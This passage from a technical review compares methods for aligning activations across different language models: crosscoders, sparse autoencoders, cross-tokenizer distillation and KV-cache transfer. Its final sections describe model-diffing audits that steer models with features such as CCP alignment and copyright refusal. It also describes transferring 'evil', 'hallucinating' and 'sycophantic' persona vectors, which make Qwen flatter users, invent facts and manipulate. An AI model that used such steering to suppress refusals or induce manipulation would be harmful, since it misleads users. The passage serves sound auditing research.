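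A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared, but the decoder vectors of these features had a cosine similarity near zero between the two models. The researchers concluded that the method overestimates what the models have in common. They therefore designated some features as shared in advance and tied their decoders, so that one vector $d_i$ had to serve both models. Tied features also had a lower sparsity penalty:

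$$\lambda_s\sum_{i\in S}f_i\lVert d_i\rVert+\lambda_f\sum_{i\in F}f_i\left(\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert\right)$$

$S$ is the set of tied features, and $F$ is the set of remaining features, which have a separate decoder vector for each model. Earlier work on models and their fine-tunes recommended a ratio $\lambda_s/\lambda_f$ of 0.1 to 0.2. Here, too many features activated at that ratio and reconstructions were poor, so the researchers had to raise it to about 0.7. They hypothesize that separately trained models differ more than a model and its fine-tune, and therefore need a stronger penalty on shared features.

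A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose a concept has the direction (1, 0) in Model A and (0, 1) in Model B. The best tied vector is the average, (0.5, 0.5), which removes only half of the total squared error. A feature with separate vectors removes all of it. In general, if the two directions have length 1 and cosine similarity $\rho$, a tied feature leaves a share of the error equal to

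$$\frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

For a fine-tune, $\rho$ is usually close to 1, and tying the vectors worsens the fit by almost nothing. At $\rho$ = 0, the tied feature fits badly, but its penalty at a strength of 1 is only 0.71$\lambda_s$, compared with 2$\lambda_f$ for separate vectors, which fit perfectly. When $\lambda_s/\lambda_f$ is 0.2, the tied feature's penalty is a fourteenth of that for separate vectors, so training favours many poorly fitting tied features. When the ratio is 0.7, the penalty is about a quarter, and training favours them less strongly.

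The best crosscoder combined tied features with a fixed limit on the number of active features per batch. It explained about 87 per cent of the variance in the activations. The researchers then sorted the features by the lengths of their decoder vectors:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert d^{\text{dense}}\rVert-\lVert d^{\text{MoE}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d^{\text{dense}}\rVert,\lVert d^{\text{MoE}}\rVert)}+1\right)$$

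A value of 0.5 means the lengths are equal, 0 means the feature exists only in the mixture-of-experts model, and 1 means it exists only in the dense model.

| Class | $\Delta$ | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts only | 0–0.3 | 910 | 4% |
| Shared | 0.3–0.7 | 18,940 | 82% |
| Dense only | 0.7–1 | 3,226 | 14% |

These limits are loose. At $\Delta$ = 0.7, the vector for the mixture of experts is still 60 per cent as long as the dense one, so a "dense-only" feature can contribute substantially to both models. Islam and colleagues use a limit of 0.9, which corresponds to 20 per cent. Features usually fall into three clear groups when researchers compare a model with its fine-tune, but they did not here, so the choice of limit matters. Chaudhari and colleagues do not report rescaling the activations. If the dense model's activations were 1.7 times as long as those of the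 mixture of experts, even a perfectly shared feature would count as dense-only.

The researchers interpret the counts as evidence that the mixture of experts learned more specialised features and the dense model more general ones. But features exclusive to the mixture of experts were active on more tokens than the shared features, while dense-only features were active on fewer. One would expect the opposite if the mixture's features were more specialised. The researchers have not yet analysed what the features represent, and they call for this to be done.

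### Cosines and tied decoders need a common frame

Comparing decoder directions has a more basic problem. If we rotate every vector in one model's residual stream and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it accordingly, the model's predictions stay the same, apart from details of normalisation. But the cosine similarity between its decoder vectors and the other model's can take any value. In two dimensions, a quarter turn changes it from 1 to 0, and a half turn changes it from 1 to −1.

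Separately trained models have no reason to end up with the same rotation, and two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero. The near-zero values in the standard crosscoder are therefore expected even if every shared feature represented exactly the same concept in both models, so they are not evidence that the crosscoder overestimated what the models share. The values near 1 for the tied features are not evidence of similarity either, because tying makes the vectors identical.

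Some of the untied features that counted as shared had cosine similarities near −1. Random rotations would not produce these, but tying could. In the example above, the tied vector (0.5, 0.5) leaves an error of (0.5, −0.5) in Model A and (−0.5, 0.5) in Model B. A second feature with these two vectors would correct both errors. Its vectors have equal lengths and a cosine similarity of −1, so it would count as shared, although its role would be to undo the effect of tying.

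An ordinary crosscoder does not need a common frame to reconstruct activations, because each model has its own decoder. The frame matters only for tying decoders or comparing their directions. Three controls would show whether either is justified:

1. Apply a random rotation to one model's activations, then train the crosscoder with tied features again. If it explains as much variance and finds as many shared features as before, the original result did not depend on a common frame.
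2. Fit an orthogonal map between the models on separate text, apply it to the decoder vectors of a standard crosscoder, and recompute the cosines. They should be clearly higher than for randomly paired features.
3. Repeat the whole comparison with two dense models that differ only in their random seed. This shows how many exclusive features appear without any difference in architecture.

### Comparing Pythia and Mamba by when features are active

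Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, avoided the frame problem by comparing when features are active instead of comparing their directions. They studied Pythia-160M, a transformer with 12 layers, and Mamba-130M, a state-space model with 24 layers. The models use the same tokenizer, so their tokens match one to one. Both have a width of 768 and were trained on the same text dataset, the Pile.

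The researchers trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after every layer of each model, with 24,576 features per layer. They recorded how strongly each feature responded to a million tokens of web text. For every Pythia feature, they then searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature with the highest correlation:

$$\rho_i=\max_j\ \mathrm{corr}(v_i^{\text{Pythia}},\,v_j^{\text{Mamba}})$$

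Each $v$ lists one feature's strengths over the million tokens. If a Pythia feature has strengths 0, 0, 0, 3 and 0 on five tokens and a Mamba feature has 0, 0, 0, 6 and 0, their correlation is 1, whatever their directions or scales. Wang and colleagues compared the result with two best cases, in which the architecture stayed the same:

| Compared with Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
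|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Pythia trained with another random seed | 0.76 |
| New sparse autoencoders on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |

Changing a model's architecture seems to affect its features little more than changing the random seed. More than 30 per cent of Pythia's features had a correlation above 0.95 with a feature in Mamba, but individual neurons in the two models showed almost no similarity. Repeating the experiment with RWKV-169M, a recurrent model, gave similar but slightly lower correlations.

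The gap of 0.02 probably understates the effect of architecture. Each Pythia feature had 589,824 candidates in Mamba's 24 layers but only 294,912 in the second Pythia model, and searching more candidates tends to produce a higher maximum. Using only 12 evenly spaced Mamba layers would make the comparison fairer.

The average also depends heavily on simple features. The highest correlations mostly came from features that respond to a single token, such as an opening bracket, while more complex features usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Two models with the same tokenizer receive identical tokens, so unsurprisingly both have a feature for an opening bracket. Models that split text differently would probably have fewer such matches. Wang and colleagues allow for complexity by subtracting each feature's best correlation with the second Pythia model from its best correlation with Mamba. The difference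 was close to zero for more than 60 per cent of features.

Matching features were also usually at similar relative depths. A feature in layer $l$ of Pythia usually had its best match around layer $2l$ of Mamba. Searching from Mamba to Pythia showed a small deviation in the early layers, where Mamba's first seven tended to match Pythia's first three. Mamba seems to use a larger share of its layers for simple features than Pythia does.

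A further experiment shows why the residual stream is a safer site than Mamba's internal state. Both models can continue a repeated pattern, so if "Protests began" appeared earlier, they predict "began" after the next "Protests". In a transformer, one attention head records which token came before "began", and a later head uses this record to find "began" again. Wang and colleagues located the equivalent in Mamba by replacing parts of its computation with values from a text in which another word followed "Protests". Replacing the state in layer 17 had by far the largest effect.

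The information entered Mamba's layer 17 state one token late. Replacing the state's input at "began" had almost no effect, but replacing it at the following token lowered the score for "began" by 9 to 17 points on the model's internal scale. In "Protests began in 1989", with one token per word, the state would contain the pair "Protests began" only at "in". A researcher who compared it with a transformer's cached vectors at "began" would miss the pair. Wang and colleagues do not know why Mamba has this delay, but they found it again in a second task. Matching tokens by their text is therefore not enough to align recurrent states.

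## Alignment judged by task performance

Distillation and cache transfer also require aligning dissimilar models, and both fields score the result on tasks. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher that may have a different tokenizer. In cache transfer, one model continues from the KV cache that another has computed. Some experiments in these fields change only the pairing rule, so they show by how many points a bad rule lowers accuracy.

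### Aligning outputs instead of activations

Most distillation methods compare the teacher's predictions with the student's. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) does this over chunks of text that both tokenizers cover with whole tokens. The method, ALM, multiplies the token probabilities in a chunk to get each model's probability for that chunk. Suppose the teacher gives the token "1989" a probability of 0.5 after "Protests began in", while the student gives "198" a probability of 0.6 and then "9" a probability of 0.5. The student's probability for the chunk is 0.3, which ALM compares with the teacher's 0.5.

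If the models shared a tokenizer, one could compare their probabilities for every vocabulary entry. The number of possible chunks is infinite, so ALM considers only two outcomes, the chunk that occurred and everything else. Leaving out a temperature setting, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{\text{chunks}} f(p_T\,\|\,p_S)+f(1-p_T\,\|\,1-p_S)$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's chunk probabilities, and $f$ measures how far apart they are. With the common Kullback–Leibler divergence, the example adds 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7), or about 0.09. The student's activation at "198" doesn't appear in this sum, and neither does the teacher's opinion of "1990". Two models could agree on every chunk and still have activations with no simple relation to each other.

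ALM also corrects for tokenization bias, in which a token boundary reveals information about what comes next. It multiplies the chunk's probability by the probability that the next token starts with a space or another character that never occurs inside a token. It can also drop chunks for which the teacher assigns a low probability to such an ending. In an ablation (an experiment that removes or replaces one component), the correction improved results substantially, and dropping the unlikely chunks helped slightly more. This indirectly supports filtering aligned pairs by what follows the boundary, though the test concerned predictions rather than activations.

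The teacher provides only one probability per chunk, which carries far less information than a full distribution over the vocabulary. To compensate, ALM can add a second loss that compares the two models' hidden states at the aligned positions in chosen layers, using a learned projection to convert the student's width to the teacher's. This loss was particularly useful in some cases where the student and teacher had the same underlying architecture, which also makes layers easiest to pair.

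Dual-space knowledge distillation (DSKD), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns the token correspondence. Each student position $i$ gets a query $q_i$ and each teacher position $j$ a key $k_j$, both computed from token embeddings. The student position then receives a weighted mixture of teacher vectors $v_j$, which carry the teacher's hidden states:

$$\tilde h_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

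Sudakov and colleagues use the same kind of weighting to match layers, but here it matches tokens. The mixture passes through the student's output layer so that both sets of predictions use the same vocabulary. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, so a large $\alpha_{ij}$ does not prove that the two positions cover the same text. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* classes DSKD among methods that transfer information from the teacher heuristically and so need ordinary next-token training as well.

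### Matching vocabulary entries

TokAlign, the predecessor of *TokAlign++*, matches the vocabularies themselves. It learns a vector for each entry from the entries that occur near it, then matches entries across tokenizers by the similarity of their vectors. A model that adopts the other vocabulary can start with the parameters of the matched entries. *TokAlign++* treats the two vocabularies as two languages and learns a dictionary between them.

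Such a dictionary pairs vocabulary entries regardless of context, while activation alignment pairs individual occurrences in text. The token "bank" has one input vector, but its activation at layer 12 depends on whether the text is about rivers or loans. A vocabulary map can therefore help align input vectors and output probabilities, but it doesn't determine which activations correspond. Activations can also correspond when vocabulary entries don't match. If one tokenizer keeps "201" whole and the other splits it into digits, the second vocabulary has no equivalent entry, but both models have an activation at the end of the number.

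In *X-Token*, Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues (2026) found that mismatched number tokens can sharply lower a test score. They distilled 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 into a 1-billion-parameter Llama, whose vocabulary has 1,100 tokens for two- and three-digit numbers, none with an exact match in Qwen's. An earlier method, GOLD, compares probabilities directly for tokens with identical strings. It pairs the rest by rank, so the most probable unmatched token in one model is compared with the most probable in the other, whatever the two tokens are. The student trained with GOLD solved 2.6 per cent of the maths word problems in the GSM8K test, while a student with a weaker teacher that shared its tokenizer solved 12.9 per cent.

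Sreenivas and colleagues address this with a table $W$ that spreads each entry in the student's vocabulary over several entries in the teacher's. The row for "201" puts about 90 per cent of its weight on "2", 9 per cent on "0" and 1 per cent on "1". The first digit gets the most weight because it is the token the teacher predicts at that point. Their P-KL version uses the table to convert the student's whole distribution into the teacher's vocabulary, while H-KL keeps GOLD's loss and uses the table only to lengthen the list of matched entries.

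With an OLMo student and the Qwen teacher, GSM8K accuracy was 4.1 per cent for GOLD, 3.8 for H-KL and 32.8 for P-KL, so lengthening the list did not help. Llama's vocabulary has a feature that may explain this. It contains 110 numbers that begin with "2", and all of them have "2" as their best match, so the loss would push the student to divide its probability equally among them. In two other settings, H-KL raised average accuracy over GOLD by 0.04 and 0.13 points, which may well be noise. P-KL's large gain comes from changing both the map and the loss.

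The same comparison gives reason for caution about judging alignment by task scores. ULD, another earlier method, compares tokens by rank, regardless of which tokens they are. With the OLMo student, its average over five tests was within 0.55 points of P-KL's and about 5.7 points above GOLD's, even though GOLD pairs identical strings. All these students also trained on ordinary next-token prediction, so they could learn from the text what they didn't learn from the pairing.

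### Three ways to hand over a cache

A KV cache contains everything that a model's attention layers keep from earlier text. If a second model could use it, that model would not have to process the text again. Three recent systems attempt this across model families with different rules:

| | Fu and colleagues | Yun and colleagues | Alabdulkareem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Cache-to-Cache (2025) | HeteroFold (September 2026) | Swarm Telepathy (October 2026) |
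| Receiver also processes the text | Yes | No | No |
| Tokens | Re-encodes each receiver token and picks one sender token | Shared boundaries, with fallback to the last one | Attention limited by character positions |
| Layers | Counts from the last layer | Equal relative depth, plus the layers four below and four above | Groups of consecutive layers |
| Trained part | Network that merges two caches | One affine map per receiver layer for keys and one for values | Small transformer, about 300 million weights |

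All three leave the language models unchanged. Fu and colleagues add a correction to the receiver's own cache, so the receiver never depends on the sender alone. Their main tests used Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters as the receiver and Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 or a larger Qwen3 as the sender. Over four multiple-choice tests, accuracy was 9.6 to 11.9 points higher than with the receiver alone, and 3.1 to 5.4 points higher than when the sender wrote the receiver a message.

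The other two systems replace the cache, which makes position encoding a problem. Rotary encoding rotates each key according to its position. In "The unbelievable result.", counting from zero, "result" is token 2 for Qwen3 and token 4 for Ministral-3, so the two models rotate its key by different amounts. In general, a fixed linear map cannot correct a difference that changes from token to token. Yun and colleagues therefore map the unrotated keys, and the receiver then rotates them according to its own token positions. Alabdulkareem and colleagues remove the sender's rotation before translating the keys and apply the receiver's afterwards.

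HeteroFold transfers caches in all six directions among Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3-14B. For two texts of about 32,000 tokens each, transferring Llama's caches to Ministral took 0.48 seconds in total, compared with 5.17 seconds for Ministral to process both texts itself. The 0.48 seconds excludes the time Llama needs to process the texts. In a test where groups of models had to pool private facts over 15 rounds, average accuracy was 30.6 per cent with transferred caches and 29.2 per cent with text messages.

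### What the wrong token rule costs

The cleanest evidence on token pairing comes from two older methods that Yun and colleagues reimplemented as baselines. KV Ridge fits regularised linear maps, and Dense Latent trains small nonlinear networks. Both were designed for models of one family, so the researchers first paired tokens by number and then switched to shared boundaries, leaving everything else alone. The averages over all six directions are:

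| Test | Dense Latent, by number | Dense Latent, boundaries | KV Ridge, by number | KV Ridge, boundaries | HeteroFold | Receiver reads the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 29.1 | 31.6 | 28.1 | 81.1 | 83.7 | 87.7 |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 1.8 | 13.8 | 2.3 | 60.4 | 71.4 | 90.2 |
| HotpotQA (long documents) | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 29.2 | 45.4 | 59.4 |
| WinoGrande (two-way choices) | 50.6 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 | 56.7 | 60.8 |

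Correcting the token rule raised KV Ridge's accuracy on the science questions from near chance to 81 per cent, but raised Dense Latent's by only 2.5 points. Something else was limiting Dense Latent's accuracy, so testing that method alone would have wrongly suggested that token pairing hardly matters for these questions.

Results also depend on the test. Chance on WinoGrande is 50 per cent, and a receiver with the full text scores only 61, which leaves little room to see an effect. HotpotQA questions require short answers that depend on facts from several passages, and answers are scored by word overlap with the correct one. No method scored above 2 points on HotpotQA with tokens paired by number.

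Yun and colleagues also replaced single components of their own method, here for transfer from Ministral to Llama:

| Version | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | HotpotQA | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.4 | 63.5 | 50.3 | 79.0 |
| Tokens paired by number | 69.2 | 7.1 | 0.7 | 24.6 |
| One sender layer instead of three | 82.0 | 46.2 | 37.9 | 71.5 |
| Each attention head mapped separately | 71.8 | 26.7 | 17.4 | 54.8 |
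| Ridge regression, no calibration | 87.0 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 47.4 |

QuALITY has four-way multiple-choice questions about long texts, so 24.6 per cent is about what guessing would score. On ARC-Challenge, the version with tokens paired by position still got 69 per cent. Length explains part of the difference, since pairing by position drifts further from the right token as a text goes on. But GSM8K problems are also short, and accuracy on them fell to 7 per cent. Solving a maths problem requires the exact numbers, each attached to the right quantity, whereas a science question can often be answered from its general subject and a few key words in the options.

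KV Ridge scored only 26.5 per cent on ARC-Challenge in the same direction with the same wrong token rule, so HeteroFold's 69.2 must come largely from how it fits its maps. The researchers used the wrong pairs both to train and to test those maps, and the fitting evidently recovered some information from partly wrong pairs. The experiment doesn't separate the harm done during fitting from the harm done when the receiver uses the cache. Fitting with correct pairs and testing with wrong ones, then the reverse, would separate them.

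The last row of the table keeps the token rule and the three layers and changes only how the map is fitted. GSM8K accuracy falls even lower than with tokens paired by number. Regression tends to produce predictions that vary too little. For example, if a feature has variance 1 and the best prediction has a correlation of 0.7 with the true value, least squares produces predictions with a variance of only 0.49 and an average squared error of 0.51. Stretching the predictions back to variance 1 raises the error to 2 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.60. The stretched predictions are less accurate but may work better as keys, because keys that vary too little make the receiver spread its attention too evenly.

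HeteroFold's maps follow the second approach. They match the mean and covariance of the receiver's keys and values, and calibration then adjusts them to reproduce the receiver's attention and its outputs. Choosing a map by its low prediction error, the usual measure of a stitch, would have led to the wrong choice here.

### One layer, three or eight

The evidence for HeteroFold's three sender layers, at offsets of −4, 0 and +4, comes partly from 100 HotpotQA prompts that Yun and colleagues had kept out of the fitting. There, three of Ministral's layers explained more of the variance in Llama's keys and values than the middle one alone. The task scores agree. For transfer from Llama to Qwen, with only the number of layers changed, they were:

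| Sender layers per receiver layer | ARC-Challenge | HotpotQA | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.9 | 22.5 | 51.6 |
| 3 | 77.1 | 49.4 | 62.9 |
| 5 | 77.0 | 48.4 | 64.4 |

Some of the gain could come from the extra inputs raising the number of weights from about 76 million to 227 million. Using five layers gave about the same result as three, but that would also happen if three layers already supplied all the useful capacity. Nobody varied the offsets while keeping three layers, so there is no evidence that four is the right distance or that the middle layer is at the right depth.

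Results from KV Ridge, which picks its eight sender layers by how well they predict the receiver's, are another reason to doubt the proportional rule. With shared boundaries, KV Ridge scored 37.5 on HotpotQA for Ministral to Llama, while ridge regression inside HeteroFold scored 6.8. The two versions also treat attention heads differently, so the layer rule may not explain the gap. Still, a simple method that chose layers from data did far better than one would expect if layers had to match in relative depth.

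The remaining evidence on layers is limited. Fu and colleagues compared matching layers by counting back from the last layer with matching them by relative depth, but they give no scores. Their system learns a gate for each layer that can switch off the sender's contribution, which limits the damage a badly matched layer can do. Alabdulkareem and colleagues did not test their layer rule separately.

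### Attention in place of token pairs

Swarm Telepathy replaces token pairs with attention and layer pairs with groups. It divides each model's layers into seven to nine consecutive groups and matches the groups in order. With eight groups, a 36-layer sender and a 32-layer receiver would have four or five sender layers matched to four receiver layers in each group. This roughly matches layers by relative depth, and how the layers within a group combine is learned during training.

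The translation starts from the receiver's own tokens and their input vectors, and each group has one block that works as follows:

1. Each receiver token attends to earlier receiver tokens inside the translating network.
2. It then attends to the sender's keys and values from the matching group of layers.
3. A small feed-forward network processes the result and passes it to the next block.
4. A linear layer turns the result into keys and values for every receiver layer in the group.

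In step 2, a mask limits each receiver token to sender tokens that end no later in the text than it does. If Qwen3 sent "The unbelievable result." to Ministral-3, the tokens "unbel" and "iev" could attend only to "The", because "unbelievable" ends after both of them. The token "able" could attend to both "The" and "unbelievable". The mask gives "unbel" the same sender information as the fallback rule of Yun and colleagues. But the translating network also has the receiver's input vector for "unbel", so it can treat the token differently from "The".

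For transfer from Qwen3-4B to Llama 3 8B, replacing this scheme with the one-token-at-a-time rule from Cache-to-Cache lowered the average score over 13 tests by 3.2 points. Repeated training runs on this pair differ by only a few tenths of a point, so the loss is probably real. It is much smaller than the effect of changing the token rule for KV Ridge and HeteroFold. One reason is that the Cache-to-Cache rule usually picks a sender token from the right word, while pairing tokens by number can pick one from a different paragraph. The trained network can also pass information between tokens, which an affine map applied to each token cannot.

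The training procedure affected task performance much more than the token rule did. Alabdulkareem and colleagues first train the network to reproduce the receiver's own cache, then train it to make the receiver predict correct answers. Using either phase alone lowered performance by 37 points, so reproducing activations was not enough to get good answers.

The tests covered ten pairs from six families on 17 benchmarks, with each score reported as a percentage of what the receiver achieves when it reads the text. The pair averages ranged from 92 to 143 per cent. The average of 98.5 per cent for Qwen3-4B to Llama 3 8B includes 123 per cent on MuSiQue, whose questions need several steps, and 70 per cent on MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems. The network had trained on the training questions of MuSiQue but not on those of MATH-500. The 143 per cent average is for a pair whose receiver,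 SmolLM3, scored only 11.5 on MuSiQue when it read the text itself.

Scores above 100 per cent could mean that the sender represented the text better, or that the network learned what a good answer looks like in each benchmark. The network receives the whole text as input vectors, so some of its output may not depend on the sender. The ablations do not include a version with the sender's cache removed.

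Other experiments show that at least some information comes from the sender. Gemma models that can process images wrote captions for pictures, and the researchers transferred only the part of the cache that covered the caption. A text-only Granite model then answered 41.6 per cent of questions about the pictures correctly, compared with 21.1 per cent when it read the caption, so the extra detail must have come through the cache. In another test, a cache from Qwen raised Llama's accuracy on Chinese exam questions from 51.2 to 65.1 per cent, although the network that translated the cache had trained only on English. Qwen itself scored 69.7 per cent.

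### Gains without a second model

A simple way to measure what the trained parts contribute is to use the same model as sender and receiver. Tokens and layers then match perfectly, and the sender has nothing to offer that the receiver lacks. Fu and colleagues ran this test with the small Qwen3 model. The average accuracies over their four benchmarks were:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
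| Receiver alone | 37.0 |
| Receiver after fine-tuning, no sender | 41.5 |
| Cache-to-Cache with the receiver as its own sender | 46.4 |
| Cache-to-Cache with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender | 48.0 |

About 86 per cent of the 11-point gain appeared without any second model. Using a different model as the sender added only 1.5 points, so the choice of model to pair with Qwen2.5 could affect only roughly that much of the result, unless bad pairs actively harmed performance. Alabdulkareem and colleagues similarly tested sending a Gemma model's cache to the same model, and its accuracy on questions about pictures rose from 34.2 to 37.4 per cent.

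The receiver's own cache can also hide a failed translation. When Fu and colleagues replaced it with the translated cache instead of adding a correction to it, average accuracy fell to 20.7 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. When they restored the receiver's cache and merged the two, accuracy was 44.9 per cent. With the larger Qwen3 as the sender, adding a stage to the merging network raised the average from 51.4 to 68.7 per cent. The token and layer rules were the same in both versions, so a 17-point change in score can come from the merging network without any improvement in the pairing.

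Baselines add another source of error. Yun and colleagues and Alabdulkareem and colleagues each built their own versions of KV Ridge, which the latter call Closed Form, and Dense Latent. Both groups tested transfer from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-8B, where the tokenizers match. KV Ridge averaged about 60 per cent in each study, but Dense Latent averaged 45 per cent over nine tests in the study by Yun and colleagues and 73.5 per cent over 17 tests in the study by Alabdulkareem and colleagues. The tests and training data differed, but so did the ranking of the two methods. A new system's lead over such a baseline is weak evidence that its way of pairing tokens or layers is better. Ablations within one system are more reliable.

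Even then, a model can score well when the transfer has lost some of the information in the activation. Yun and colleagues transferred the caches for 100 GSM8K questions from Ministral to Llama and asked Llama to restate each question without seeing its text. Llama repeated 16 of them exactly, compared with all 100 when it had read the text. Using caches transferred in the same direction, it solved 63.5 per cent of the GSM8K problems, so it must have solved many whose wording it could not reproduce. This loss may be acceptable in a system that only has to answer questions, but it would be more serious for model diffing, because a feature that responds to particular wording could seem to be missing from one model when the translation had lost it.

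## Two full comparisons of unrelated models

Jiralerspong and Bricken ran two comparisons of unrelated models, which forced them to make every pairing decision at once:

| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Different | Different (199,998 and 151,643 tokens) | Match decoded text, keep the last token of each match |
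| Depth | 32 and 36 layers | 24 and 36 layers | One middle layer per model (12 and 16 in the second pair) |
| Width | 4,096 in both | 2,880 and 4,096 | Separate encoder and decoder for each model |
| Design | Both dense | Mixture of experts and dense | Use the residual stream |
| Scale | Different | Different | Rescale to a common median length, leave out very long vectors |

The layers of the first pair are described only as "middle layers", and no reason is given for choosing layers 12 and 16 in the second. Layer 12 is halfway through GPT-OSS, but layer 16 is only 44 per cent of the way through the DeepSeek model. Matching relative depth would have given layer 18, and matching distance from the last layer would have given layer 24.

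Llama and Qwen may also be an unusually easy pair. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) used linear maps to let one model generate text from another's late activations. This worked between Qwen and Llama models but failed whenever only one model was a Gemma. The study attributes the success to overlapping vocabularies. The overlap score was 0.64 for Qwen and Llama and about 0.06 for the pairs with Gemma.

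### Reserving features for each model

Researchers using a standard crosscoder look for exclusive features after training, by comparing the lengths of each feature's two decoder vectors. But training favors shared features over exclusive ones, because a shared feature reduces the error for both models at once. Even for the 500 features most skewed towards Llama, the Qwen vector was typically about an eighth as long as the Llama vector.

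Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) instead divides the dictionary before training. Some features can read from and write to only Model A, others only Model B, and the rest both. With $f_A$, $f_B$ and $f_S$ as the strengths of the three groups, training minimises

$$\lVert x_A-\hat{x}_A(f_A,f_S)\rVert^2+\lVert x_B-\hat{x}_B(f_B,f_S)\rVert^2$$

plus a small term that revives features that have stopped activating. The main version reserves 5 per cent of its 131,072 features for each model, or 6,554 apiece, and leaves 117,964 to be shared.

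The number of exclusive features is therefore a setting, not a finding. A DFC that compared a model with itself would still have 13,108 places for exclusive features, and training could fill many of them. With a standard crosscoder, the researcher has to make a similar choice by picking a cut-off, as Chaudhari and colleagues did for their small dense and mixture-of-experts models.

Each crosscoder trained for 100,000 steps of 2,048 pairs, or about two passes through the 100 million aligned pairs. On Llama and Qwen, both the DFC and a standard crosscoder explained 0.817 of the variance. This shows that reserving features did not hurt reconstruction, but it is weak evidence that the pairs are correct, since a crosscoder can also reconstruct wrongly paired activations. Training another crosscoder on shuffled rows would show how much of the 0.817 depends on correct pairs.

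### Features that steering confirmed

Jiralerspong and Bricken had a language model, Claude Opus 4.1, describe the features and flag those that might matter for safety. They then steered the models by amplifying or suppressing promising candidates. These features had the clearest effects:

| Feature | Model | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party (CCP) alignment | Qwen | Amplifying it produces propaganda; suppressing it makes the model discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre |
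| Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending (three features) | Qwen | Amplifying them brings government positions into answers to "What's on your mind?" |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | Amplifying it produces claims of US superiority; suppressing it has no clear effect |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS | Suppressing it makes the model attempt song lyrics, mostly invented; amplifying it makes the model refuse a sandwich recipe |
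| ChatGPT identity | GPT-OSS | Amplifying it makes the model mention ChatGPT reliably, but only after its text loses coherence |
| CCP alignment | DeepSeek | Much the same as in Qwen |

For the CCP and American exceptionalism features, the researchers also asked the models about other countries. The models still brought up the Communist Party or the United States, so the features do not represent propaganda or national pride in general. The copyright feature is the most useful example for auditing because the researchers had not known about this difference, whereas earlier work had led them to expect the political features.

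Anthropic cites the second CCP feature as confirmation that the method consistently finds similar behaviours across models. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because DeepSeek built its model by further training Qwen3-8B's base model, which may already have had the feature.

The researchers repeated the Llama and Qwen comparison with smaller partitions and other random seeds:

| Feature | 1% reserved per model | 3% reserved | 5% reserved, three seeds | Standard crosscoder |
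|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | Found | Found | 3 of 3 | Found |
| American exceptionalism | Found | Found | 2 of 3 | Not found |
| Chinese lending | Not found | Found | 2 of 3 | Not found |
| Hong Kong | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 | Not found |
| Taiwan | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 | Not found |

Features about Falun Gong, the origins of COVID-19 and the South China Sea each appeared in only one run. The standard for counting a feature as found was also somewhat loose. In one of the three 5 per cent runs, the feature counted as CCP alignment responded to authoritarian governments in general, especially communist ones.

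Broad features are therefore fairly stable, unlike narrow ones. But the runs changed only the partition, the seed or the type of crosscoder. No experiment in the paper or its appendices varies the layers or the token rule, so a mistake in either could recur in every run and make a false difference look stable.

How much a pairing error would matter depends on the claim. A DFC computes the strength of a Qwen-exclusive feature from Qwen's activations alone, and steering Qwen with that feature requires no second model. The evidence that the CCP feature controls censorship in Qwen would therefore hold even if every pair were wrong. The finding that GPT-OSS refuses requests for song lyrics that the DeepSeek model attempts would also hold, since anyone can check it by prompting both models. The further claim that the other model has no counterpart to the feature does depend on correct pairs.

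### Carrying a persona from Llama to Qwen

The main test of the shared features was to transfer steering vectors that the crosscoder had played no part in finding. Jiralerspong and Bricken used an existing method to derive three persona vectors in Llama, for evil, hallucinating and sycophantic behaviour. They then translated each one into Qwen's space:

1. Find the ten shared features whose Llama decoder vectors are most similar to the persona vector.
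2. Take a weighted average of the same features' Qwen decoder vectors, using the cosine similarities as weights.
3. Rescale the result to the length of the original vector.

No single feature matched a persona closely. The highest cosine similarities were 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination. A combination of ten weak matches can still match more closely than any one of them. If the ten sycophancy directions were at right angles to each other, their weighted sum in Llama would have a cosine similarity of 0.79 with the original vector. Any overlap between them would probably lower this.

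Steering Qwen with the translated vectors made it flatter the user, invent Nobel Prize winners and give manipulative answers. The evil persona took a different form in Llama, whose answers were dark and nihilistic. The researchers call the transfer strong evidence of a meaningfully aligned space.

The transfer is good evidence that at least some shared features mean similar things in both models, which would be unlikely if the rows were mostly wrong. But the only evidence is sample answers from Llama-to-Qwen transfer, with no scores or control vectors. The hallucination result is the least convincing. The closest features to the hallucination vector have descriptions such as formal writing, corporate language, and colons and spaces in structured data, which have little to do with making things up. Qwen might also invent prizewinners when steered in many other directions. Steering it with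 ten random shared features, scaled to the same length, would test this. Repeating the transfer with layers 2 or 4 steps away would show whether the result depends on the chosen pair of layers.

### An exclusivity score that needs pairs too

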